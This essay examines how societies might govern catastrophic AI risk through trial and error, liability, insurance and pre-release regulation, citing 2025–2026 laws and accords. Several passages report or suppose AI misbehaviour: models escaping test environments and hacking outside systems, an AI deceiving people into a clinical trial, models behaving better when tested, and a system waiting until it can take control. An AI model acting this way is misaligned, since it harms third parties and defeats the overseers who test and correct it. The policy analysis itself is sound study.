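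A later guide to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, explains that "normal" does not mean predictable. For example, the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, as did some of the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, while widely predicted election manipulation had not materialised when the guide appeared in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to prepare for surprises instead of relying on forecasts.

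The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI really is normal in this sense. He thinks its dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* with the example of computer worms, programs that spread through networks by themselves and have caused billions of dollars in damage. Societies responded with safer browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who report flaws, without restricting access to computers.

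They also admit this transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and government action might have reduced the harm. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their case for learning from failure is therefore partly a recommendation, much of which societies have not yet followed.

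Slow adoption is also less certain than it was in 2025. StrongDM makes security software whose code no person reviews, which suggests that firms can delegate important work quickly when no regulator prevents it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) notes that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He thinks the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for instance because AI systems begin to improve themselves. He is not very worried about that possibility, but he accepts that future effects could then look very different from past ones.

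### What has to be true

Trial and error can protect society from a catastrophe only if four conditions hold for the danger in question:

1. **Failures start small.** The cause of the possible catastrophe first produces failures from which society can recover.
2. **Their causes can be seen.** Investigators can trace these failures to the cause that they share with the larger danger.
3. **People act on them.** Those who can change the dangerous practice do so wherever it exists, even if the failure cost them nothing.
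4. **There is time.** The change takes effect before the catastrophe happens or becomes unavoidable.

Boilers met the first condition, since even a terrible explosion destroyed only one boat or factory. A gradual loss of human control might not meet it, because each step in handing decisions to AI could look like a success.

The cause of a harm can also stay hidden after people have noticed the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where a crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the recommendation systems cause. Boiler engineers had wreckage to examine and still argued for years about the role of explosive gas. If an AI system contributes to thousands of small decisions, investigators may have even less evidence.

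Knowing the cause does not guarantee action either. Congress had the Franklin Institute's findings when it passed the weak law of 1838, but it did not pass a strong one until 1852. Incident reports can spread the lesson, but firms may still not change their behaviour, especially if the change would help their rivals or protect only outsiders.

The OpenAI Foundation calls speed the one critical difference between AI and earlier technologies. People had millennia to learn to live with fire, and Americans lived with exploding steamboats for 36 years before the 1852 law. Formal models can help show whether adopting AI early gives people more time to learn or uses it up, but simple arithmetic shows the basic problem. Suppose society needs five years to trace a failure and correct its cause. If the worst possible harm from such a failure doubles every ten years, it will be about 1.4 times as large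 by then. If it doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large, and a danger that was easy to survive when people first noticed it may have become hard to survive.

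## The case for making firms pay: liability and insurance

Trial and error takes time, and the errors hurt people. Making firms pay for the harm they cause might avoid both problems, because a manager who expects the firm to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, even if no such accident has ever happened.

### How a future bill changes a decision today

Suppose an AI company's system has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage to outsiders, an expected harm of $10 million a year. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve that chance, saving outsiders an average of $5 million a year. A company that pays for none of the harm gains nothing by buying the safeguard. If the law makes the company pay for more than 60% of the harm, buying the safeguard costs it less on average than going without.

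This is how ex post liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs, can deter carelessness in advance. It also changes which firms grow. In the earlier example of firms that harm outsiders, selection favored careful firms once careless ones had to pay for more than a quarter of the harm.

How much a firm pays depends on the legal rule. The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most detailed case for using liability against AI catastrophe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that people harmed by an AI system in the United States usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts apply this test narrowly. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. An AI developer that ran all the standard safety tests would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers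 knew the tests were inadequate.

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. The developer would then pay for the harm however careful it had been, so it would have to consider whether to release a system at all, as well as which tests to run beforehand.

### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

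The best argument for AI liability is that it doesn't require regulators to know which precautions to require. A court only has to establish what harm occurred and who caused it. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil told Daniel Filan that most of the expertise is inside the AI companies, and that liability gives them a reason to use it. For example, a company might delay a release by six months until researchers had better tools for inspecting the system.

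But a firm can know more about its risks than a regulator does and still underestimate them. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, warns in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. A company that sees no danger does not expect to pay damages, however large they would be.

The ability to pay counts heavily against liability, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns.

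A firm may also avoid being sued. Victims can often trace a break-in by an AI agent to a particular system, but Weil accepts that nobody could sue over misinformation spread by AI systems, or over harm that results from a long chain of causes. If one company published a powerful model and its rivals then rushed out unsafe products, victims could sue the rivals but not the first company. It would be even harder to sue over a gradual loss of human influence, since thousands of firms would each contribute a little and many of their customers would be pleased.

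Administrative cost matters least here. Shavell counts lawyers' fees, litigants' time and the running of the courts as part of this cost. Liability can save money when accidents are rare, because only an accident leads to a trial, while inspectors have to visit careful firms as well as careless ones. But only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so supervising them would cost little compared with the harm at stake.

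Shavell argued in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. Regulation alone falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability alone falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. In a 1983 working paper, he also wrote that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment usually call for direct constraints.

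Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments write proper rules. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that it should have a larger role because it deals directly with the main problem, that AI companies put others at risk. He does not object to rules as long as obeying them does not excuse a company from liability.

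### Why paying afterwards can be better than a ban

Liability has another advantage if nobody knows in advance which technologies are harmful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technologies, A and B, either of which may turn out to harm outsiders. People can discover the harm only by using the technology. After some initial experience, researchers decide which technology to improve and firms decide which to use.

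Suppose each improvement adds 10 to a technology's value to its users, and a harmful technology causes 15 in damage. After one improvement, a harmful technology is worth 10, which is less than the damage it causes, so nobody should use it. After two, it is worth 20, so society gains from its use. It can therefore make sense to keep improving a technology that people already know is harmful.

A ban on using A removes this possibility. A ban on research into A is worse, because firms keep using the harmful version they already have. A tax equal to the damage lets firms use A once it is good enough to be worth the tax. But if a government can tax only known harms, the tax pushes firms towards B, whose dangers are still uncertain. Under liability, firms that choose B have to allow for the chance that B will prove harmful too. In Gans's model, liability therefore does at least as well as the tax,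 which does at least as well as a ban on use.

This ranking holds even when firms can pay only as much as the technology earned. But Gans assumes that the damage is at most twice the value of one improvement, so firms can always pay at least half of it. In the model, people can also stop using a harmful technology and keep using the other. Gans notes that if the harm is greater than even an improved technology's benefits, the case for prohibition becomes stronger. The model is therefore a good argument for liability when harm is moderate and reversible.

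### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it may cause. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a $5 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $50 billion (0.5% × $10 trillion), ten times its cost. But the firm cannot lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so it declines the precaution, which would reduce its own expected payments by only $0.5 billion.

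The firm would make the same decision if the harm were $100 trillion, because it would be bankrupt either way. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm were worth at least $1 trillion.

A few technology companies are worth more than that. One worth $3 trillion would buy this precaution, but it would refuse an equally effective one costing $20 billion, even though the benefit to society would still far exceed the cost. Even this is optimistic, because the company's shares would collapse after a catastrophe and a court could collect much less. Liability works better against giant companies than small ones, so it fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to keep power dispersed.

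In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asked whether real companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many AI start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI's position was uncertain. The leading start-ups have grown a great deal since 2025, but $20 billion is only 0.2% of the harm in the example.

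Trout reports strong evidence from environmental cases that firms unable to pay for damage take less care. In theory, a firm close to bankruptcy may instead spend freely on safety, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. But this effect matters little when the harm is very unlikely, as a catastrophe is.

Trout nevertheless doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem at AI companies. Few people would expect the heads of OpenAI or xAI to behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Overconfidence and the race for customers may influence them more. This does not make the arithmetic wrong, but richer firms would not necessarily be more careful.

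If people had died out, or had permanently lost control of their institutions, there would be no claimant and no independent court to enforce liability. A firm can therefore expect to pay nothing for such an outcome, however much it is worth. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases where compensation is not feasible.

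AI companies sometimes propose liability as a way to address catastrophic harm. In 2024, Anthropic urged California lawmakers to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" by holding companies responsible for catastrophes that occur. Weil objects that no court could hold anyone responsible if AI caused human extinction, and that Anthropic's own chief executive had signed a statement warning of that risk.

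### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. Some AI failures will do limited, recoverable harm but reveal a cause that could also have produced a catastrophe. Weil calls these "warning shots". Courts would make the company compensate its victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

For example, suppose a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the company released a system willing to deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system of that kind might have waited until it could do something much worse.

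For full deterrence, the extra damages have to equal the expected harm from the catastrophe divided by the chance of a warning failure. The firm in the example creates $100 billion in expected harm (a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe). If the chance of a warning failure is 20%, the damages have to be $500 billion, five times what the firm is worth. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% instead of 1%, the damages fall to $5 billion, which the firm can pay.

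| Chance of catastrophe | Expected catastrophic harm | Damages needed if a warning failure has a 20% chance | Damages needed if it has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | $500 billion | $10 trillion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $50 billion | $1 trillion |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $5 billion | $100 billion |

The harm is 100 times what the firm is worth, so the firm can pay in full only if warning failures are at least 100 times as likely as catastrophes. Weil similarly argues that punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the most that insurance would pay if there are 1,000 warning failures for every catastrophe. If there are only ten, the damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks.

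Damages that are too small for full deterrence can still do a lot to encourage precautions. Suppose the firm expects to lose all $100 billion if a warning failure occurs, and the $5 billion precaution would halve the chance of warning failures as well as of catastrophe. The precaution would then save the firm about $10 billion in expected payments (10% × $100 billion), compared with $0.5 billion under ordinary liability, so the firm would buy it.

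This works only if the same precaution reduces both dangers. A firm could save just as much by preventing the small failures that lead to lawsuits without fixing the cause of the large one. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion under his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would set higher damages where the measures that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk, and lower damages otherwise. A court would have to judge whether those measures reduce the large risk, for technology that its developers do not fully understand.

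American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never calculated them from harm that did not occur. The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensatory damages. Judges could make some of these changes, but they cannot announce a policy before a case reaches them. Weil therefore thinks legislation is more likely to work, especially if AI advances too fast for early lawsuits to influence developers.

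Juries would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe after hearing experts who disagree about it. Weil told Filan that juries do not need to be accurate, as long as their estimates are not consistently too high or too low. This is reasonable for a firm that can pay whatever a jury awards, but less so for one that may go bankrupt. Suppose the correct award is $80 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $140 billion. The average award is correct, but a firm worth $100 billion would pay either $20 billion or $100 billion, an average of only $60 billion.

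Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that a developer learns little about what to fix from the possibility of a damages award years later. The developer may see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research.

Weil's proposal is the best available answer to the claim that liability must come too late, because it takes effect while courts and claimants still exist. He concedes that it would fail if company leaders expected few failures that would serve as warnings. A system that behaved well until it could take control would produce hardly any such failures.

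### What insurers can and cannot do

Insurance could make liability more effective by turning an uncertain future payment into a premium the firm pays now. But it could also create moral hazard, making firms more careless because the insurer will pay for their accidents. Insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

Insurers can charge risky firms more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect them, and refuse cover to those that ignore safety standards. Steam boiler insurers did much of this. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that harm third parties, because customers already press firms to avoid everyday product faults. Insurance works best when the insurer specialises in one industry and has little competition. Otherwise, rivals can wait for an insurer to make a client safer, then offer that client a lower price. The most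 successful insurers have often been mutuals, which belong to the firms they insure.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could profit from a legal requirement to insure AI, although it did not fund the research. But Trout does not claim that every such requirement would help. One that covered many small risks, set a low limit of about $100 million, and let insurers exclude catastrophes would achieve little. Large companies could also satisfy it through insurers they own. Trout recommends requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, from an insurer they do not individually own.

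Even that would barely change the sums in the trillion-dollar example. If the $100 billion firm also had $20 billion of insurance, halving the chance of catastrophe would save the firm and its insurer $0.6 billion together, instead of the $0.5 billion the firm would save alone. The precaution would still cost $5 billion. For harm on that scale, an insurer's inspections and conditions matter much more than the money it has at stake.

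Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest raising more money through catastrophe bonds, which would pay investors high interest but lose them their money if a specified AI disaster occurred. They estimate that five leading companies could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover this way. That could compensate victims of a serious cyberattack, but it is tiny compared with the losses from a societal catastrophe.

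Insurers may also be poor judges of how safely an AI company works. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued this in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), drawing on insurance against cyberattacks. Trout reports their view that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company and will base premiums on crude features such as its size and the industries it serves. A company would then save little on premiums by taking more care.

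Trout replies that insurers can demand specific protections without pricing them exactly, as cyber insurers do when they require clients to log in with more than a password. Crude premiums could also discourage companies from releasing AI too widely or too soon. These are fair points, but an insurer can demand a protection only once somebody knows it works.

Many insurers are avoiding the risk instead. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most AI harms seen so far, such as false information from a chatbot. But Trout found that insurers were adding AI exclusions as losses grew, and that almost all policies already excluded failures of critical infrastructure.

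Legal scholars disagree about how well insurance will work for the AI harms that can be insured. Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect insurers to meet the demand for AI cover, as they did for earlier kinds of liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could make insuring against injury so expensive that the people the rule is supposed to protect end up worse off.

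### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised many of the same problems. In the industry's early years, insurers would not cover power plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to insurance pools for American reactors and capped what the industry would pay after an accident. Trout describes the resulting liability as strict and exclusive, meaning plant operators pay regardless of fault and victims do not have to work out which supplier was responsible.

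American Nuclear Insurers, which provides this cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Operators also have their own mutual insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's removal.

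This is encouraging evidence that insurers and rival firms can supervise a dangerous industry before a disaster. It doesn't show that they could do so alone, because the same plants were also subject to federal rules and inspections. Engineers knew how to make a reactor safe, which Weil considers the main difference from advanced AI.

Weil and Trout disagree about the cap. Weil thinks it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because a company has no financial reason to avoid harm above the cap. Trout thinks a cap keeps insurance affordable, and that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful. The cap weakens deterrence only if it is lower than what the company could pay.

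Another part of the act makes every reactor operator contribute after a serious accident at any one of them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests something similar for AI. Each leading developer would owe a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, which would give them all a reason to watch their rivals. If five firms worth $100 billion each had to pay everything they owned after a catastrophe, halving the 1% chance of one would reduce their combined expected losses by $2.5 billion. That is five times the reduction for a single firm, but only half of what the precaution costs.

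This kind of sharing also makes the group bear a loss that would otherwise have ruined one firm. Careful firms would then no longer gain an advantage over careless ones after an accident, so sharing would have to work by making firms press each other to be careful beforehand.

Governments can act as the last insurer when private cover runs out, as the American government does for terrorism. This doesn't automatically make anyone safer. Trout notes that the government charged nuclear operators for protection by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so a well-run plant paid the same as a badly run one of equal size.

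Trout would charge AI developers a fee before each large training run, equal to the catastrophic harm that experts expect from it. The experts would include the developers, and a payment scheme would reward honest estimates. If the 1% chance in the example came from a single training run, the fee would be $100 billion. Halving the risk would save the firm $50 billion, so it would have reason to spend $5 billion on the precaution. Because the firm pays before training, the fee works even if nobody survives the catastrophe to sue for damages.

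But setting the fee requires knowing the risk. If the experts put the chance at 0.01%, the fee would be only $1 billion, and the firm would refuse the precaution because the precaution would save it just $0.5 billion. The government would also need much of the knowledge that liability was supposed to make unnecessary. The fee is closer to a tax than to liability, since the firm pays it whether or not any harm occurs.

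### What the law requires now

Courts are still working out how existing law applies to AI. Reti and Weil describe seven lawsuits from November 2025 in which families alleged that AI developers' chatbots caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. These cases may make companies more careful about their products, but the victims are identifiable and the companies can afford to pay for the harm.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024) extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers harm to individuals, such as injury and damage to their property. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law.

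Other American proposals would have private organisations check AI developers, and some would give approved developers protection from lawsuits. Weil describes a California bill, SB 813, that would have shielded developers from liability if they met standards set by an accredited private body. It failed in 2026. That same year, Connecticut passed a law that lets the state approve up to five such bodies in a pilot scheme. Approval from one of these bodies would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it.

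The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors who report to federal officials. Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could look for the agency most willing to approve their securities.

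A legal shield would make matters worse by giving companies a reason to do only what earns the shield. If courts stopped making approved firms pay damages, the careless ones among them would regain the advantage that liability had taken away.

Weil would require liability insurance instead, so that an insurer loses money if it wrongly judges a developer to be safe. But he expects premiums to reflect only harms that an insurer could pay for. Beyond that limit, neither the insurer nor the developer could pay the damages, so Weil also wants public oversight of the most extreme risks.

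## The case for rules before harm

Governments can oversee the most extreme risks through ex ante regulation, which requires safety measures or permission before any harm occurs. These rules can work even if the firm couldn't pay for the damage or no court would survive the catastrophe. But officials must know what to require, and the firms they supervise usually know more than they do.

### Why a rule can reach a firm that liability cannot

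The $100 billion firm in the earlier example refused a $5 billion precaution that would have halved its 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Suppose a regulator now requires the precaution, and inspectors catch half the firms that skip it. Any fine above $10 billion makes skipping it unprofitable, because the expected fine exceeds the $5 billion saved. The firm can pay a fine of that size, although it could not pay for $10 trillion of harm.

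A rule can fine firms for skipping a precaution before any harm occurs. The fine only has to be large compared with the cost of the precaution, however large the possible harm, and the government can collect it before a catastrophe that could destroy the government itself. The rule also applies to rivals, so a careful firm is no longer at a disadvantage to less careful ones.

The regulator has to know roughly how large the danger is. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, a precaution that works saves society $50 billion on average, so requiring it makes sense even if it has only a one in five chance of working. But if the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, a precaution that is certain to work saves only $0.5 billion, and the rule wastes most of the money spent on the precaution. Officials can also require the wrong thing, as a steam boiler law based on the explosive-gas theory would have done.

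### Five kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | How it works | What officials have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing or approval | A firm may not train or release a system until a regulator agrees | What evidence would show that the system is safe enough |
| Required safety measures | Every firm has to install particular protections | Which protections work |
| Outside audits | An independent expert checks a firm's controls | What a working control looks like, and who is competent to judge it |
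| Limits on use | Firms may not hand certain decisions to AI, or have to keep a person in charge of them | Which decisions society could not take back |
| Taxes on risk | A firm pays more if it creates more danger | Roughly how large the danger is |

All five can act before anything has gone wrong. Audits are the weakest on their own, because a finding changes nothing unless somebody is required to act on it. Regulators also have powers that they mostly use after a failure. California suspended Cruise's driverless car permits in October 2023, after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian.

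Limits on how AI is used apply most directly to delegation. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, although no AI system had ever caused a nuclear accident. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes human oversight requirements for AI used in hiring and lending. Such limits don't require anyone to estimate how dangerous a particular model is. But human oversight can become a formality if the person in charge approves whatever the system proposes, as some reviewers of AI-written code seem to do.

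A tax can correct a shared loss that every firm already foresees. In the layoffs example, taxing each automated job at 30% of its wage would cut the share of jobs each firm automates from 65% to 35%, the level best for all of them (0.70 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.35). The government would need good estimates of lost sales to set that rate, but it could do so before mass layoffs occur.

### An approval scheme for frontier AI

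In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing AI, with risk assessments before release, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a detailed licensing system for frontier AI, meaning the most generally capable models. The design was based mostly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft.

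The scheme would cover any model that a firm plans to train with more than some very large amount of computation. The firm would then have to pass four stages:

| Stage | What the firm has to show | What happens if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities will develop, and proof of agreed safety and security measures | The firm may not train the model |
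| During training | A plan with experiments for every item on the regulator's list of requirements | The firm has no agreed route to release |
| After training | Experimental results that satisfy the whole list | The firm may not release the model |
| After release | That it is keeping to the conditions of release and the continuing safety measures | The regulator can order a recall |

The scheme starts before training because a trained model is dangerous even if nobody sells it. A thief can steal the whole model by copying the file of numbers that determines its behaviour, and a firm can use an unapproved model internally. Events in 2026 support this choice. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Meta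 and OpenAI have also disclosed models that got beyond their tests. A regulator who first examined these models just before release would have been too late to prevent these incidents.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a regulator would struggle to detect secret internal use, write a complete list of requirements, and find experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. The computation threshold might also miss dangerous models or cover harmless ones.

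The United States has not adopted the scheme. When *Certified Safe* appeared, the only federal measures were reporting requirements in an executive order, and no existing model was large enough to trigger them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed another that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. According to Newsday (2026), developers are free to decline. Since 2023, China has required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, though the assessments focus heavily on political content.

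### Why drugs and aircraft are easier to approve

Requiring approval can stop a harm that nobody has foreseen, because the regulator can block a product that the firm hasn't proved safe, without having to prove it dangerous. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze that killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

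In 1960, the FDA's Frances Kelsey used that power to hold up thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She didn't yet know that it caused birth defects, but she thought the company's evidence was too thin. Thousands of children were born with defects abroad, while *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17. A law that Congress had passed after a very different disaster thus prevented most of the harm thalidomide would have done there.

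A drug firm tests a compound for toxicity before giving it to volunteers in several phases, the later ones involving thousands of patients. FDA experts then take six to ten months to review the results. Aircraft makers test parts and prototypes on the ground and in the air. According to *Certified Safe*, American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication, on more than ten million flights a year. A collision between an airliner and an army helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025, but that was not a failure of aircraft approval.

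Trials are much less informative about rare catastrophes. If n independent tests produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So if a trial of 3,000 patients finds no case of some side effect, that side effect probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 may still have the side effect, but doctors can notice it and the FDA can withdraw the drug.

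Suppose an AI system carries out 100 million tasks a day, and any one failure could be catastrophic. To show by testing alone that the chance of catastrophe over a year is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 110 trillion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better than usual.

Aircraft engineers face a similar problem, but they understand the physics well enough to infer the risk to a whole aircraft from tests on its parts, without flying a prototype a billion times. Nobody has an equally good theory of how AI models fail. An approval scheme could instead test whether a model is able to cause a catastrophe at all, which is easier, but that test becomes less useful as models become more capable. *Certified Safe* therefore makes better evaluation techniques one of its urgent recommendations.

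### The duties already in law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but each developer sets its own danger thresholds.

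New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop or operate a frontier model. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that may pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

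In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to form their teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

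| Measure | Required before harm | Required only after an incident | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; risk report by the time of release; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Report to the state | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar documents, plus a disclosure statement | Report to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
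| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Notice to the Commission; testing; reduction of systemic risks; security | Report and corrective measures | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Internal controls and team; outside auditor; board oversight | Repair of problems found | None |

None of these measures requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model, although the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one that poses a serious systemic risk. California's fines are much smaller than the EU's. A company that saved $5 billion by skipping a precaution would have to commit 5,000 violations before California's fines matched the saving. The EU could fine a company with €50 billion in turnover €1.5 billion.

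Both state laws also define catastrophe narrowly. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A gradual transfer of control through thousands of ordinary business decisions would not meet that definition.

### What regulators don't know, and when they learn it

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) accepts that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and describes SB 53 as a way to make them share it so that officials can check their claims. Requiring approval goes further by making the company produce the evidence. Officials still need expertise to judge that evidence, but less than they would need to devise the precautions themselves.

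The Boeing 737 MAX shows how regulation can fail when the regulator depends on the firm for expertise. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, which left it with little protection against deception by the company. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled officials about the flight control system involved in both crashes. AI regulators could easily become just as dependent, since AI companies can pay experts far more than a government can.

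Rules also lag. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and finished amending it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law will take effect about a year and a half after it first passed. California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but the law did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is partly because SB 53 generally counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

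Ziosi calls the choice of when to regulate an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Starting there is sensible where officials don't yet know what to require, but disclosing risks doesn't reduce them.

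Some of the lag is avoidable. Congress gave the FDA a general power to demand evidence, so it doesn't have to rewrite the drug laws for each new compound. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) stresses that New York has given its financial regulator broad power to write rules. California will review its definitions every year.

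### Who shapes the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process known as regulatory capture. An AI company could do this by weakening the rules, or by supporting rules so expensive to follow that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

AI safety rules have also been weakened before they became final. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators diluted SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and gave up provisions on liability. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. A draft of the June 2026 executive order gave the government 90 days with a model before release, while the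 signed order allows 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) relates a consultant's account that industry pushback delayed the signing.

Lobbying doesn't prove capture, because companies are sometimes right that a draft is bad. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the first RAISE Act imposed broad duties without being specific enough. Companies can also change sides. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed the law before its own models' escape led it to ask for a tougher one. Rules before harm are supposed to make it unnecessary to wait for such a failure.

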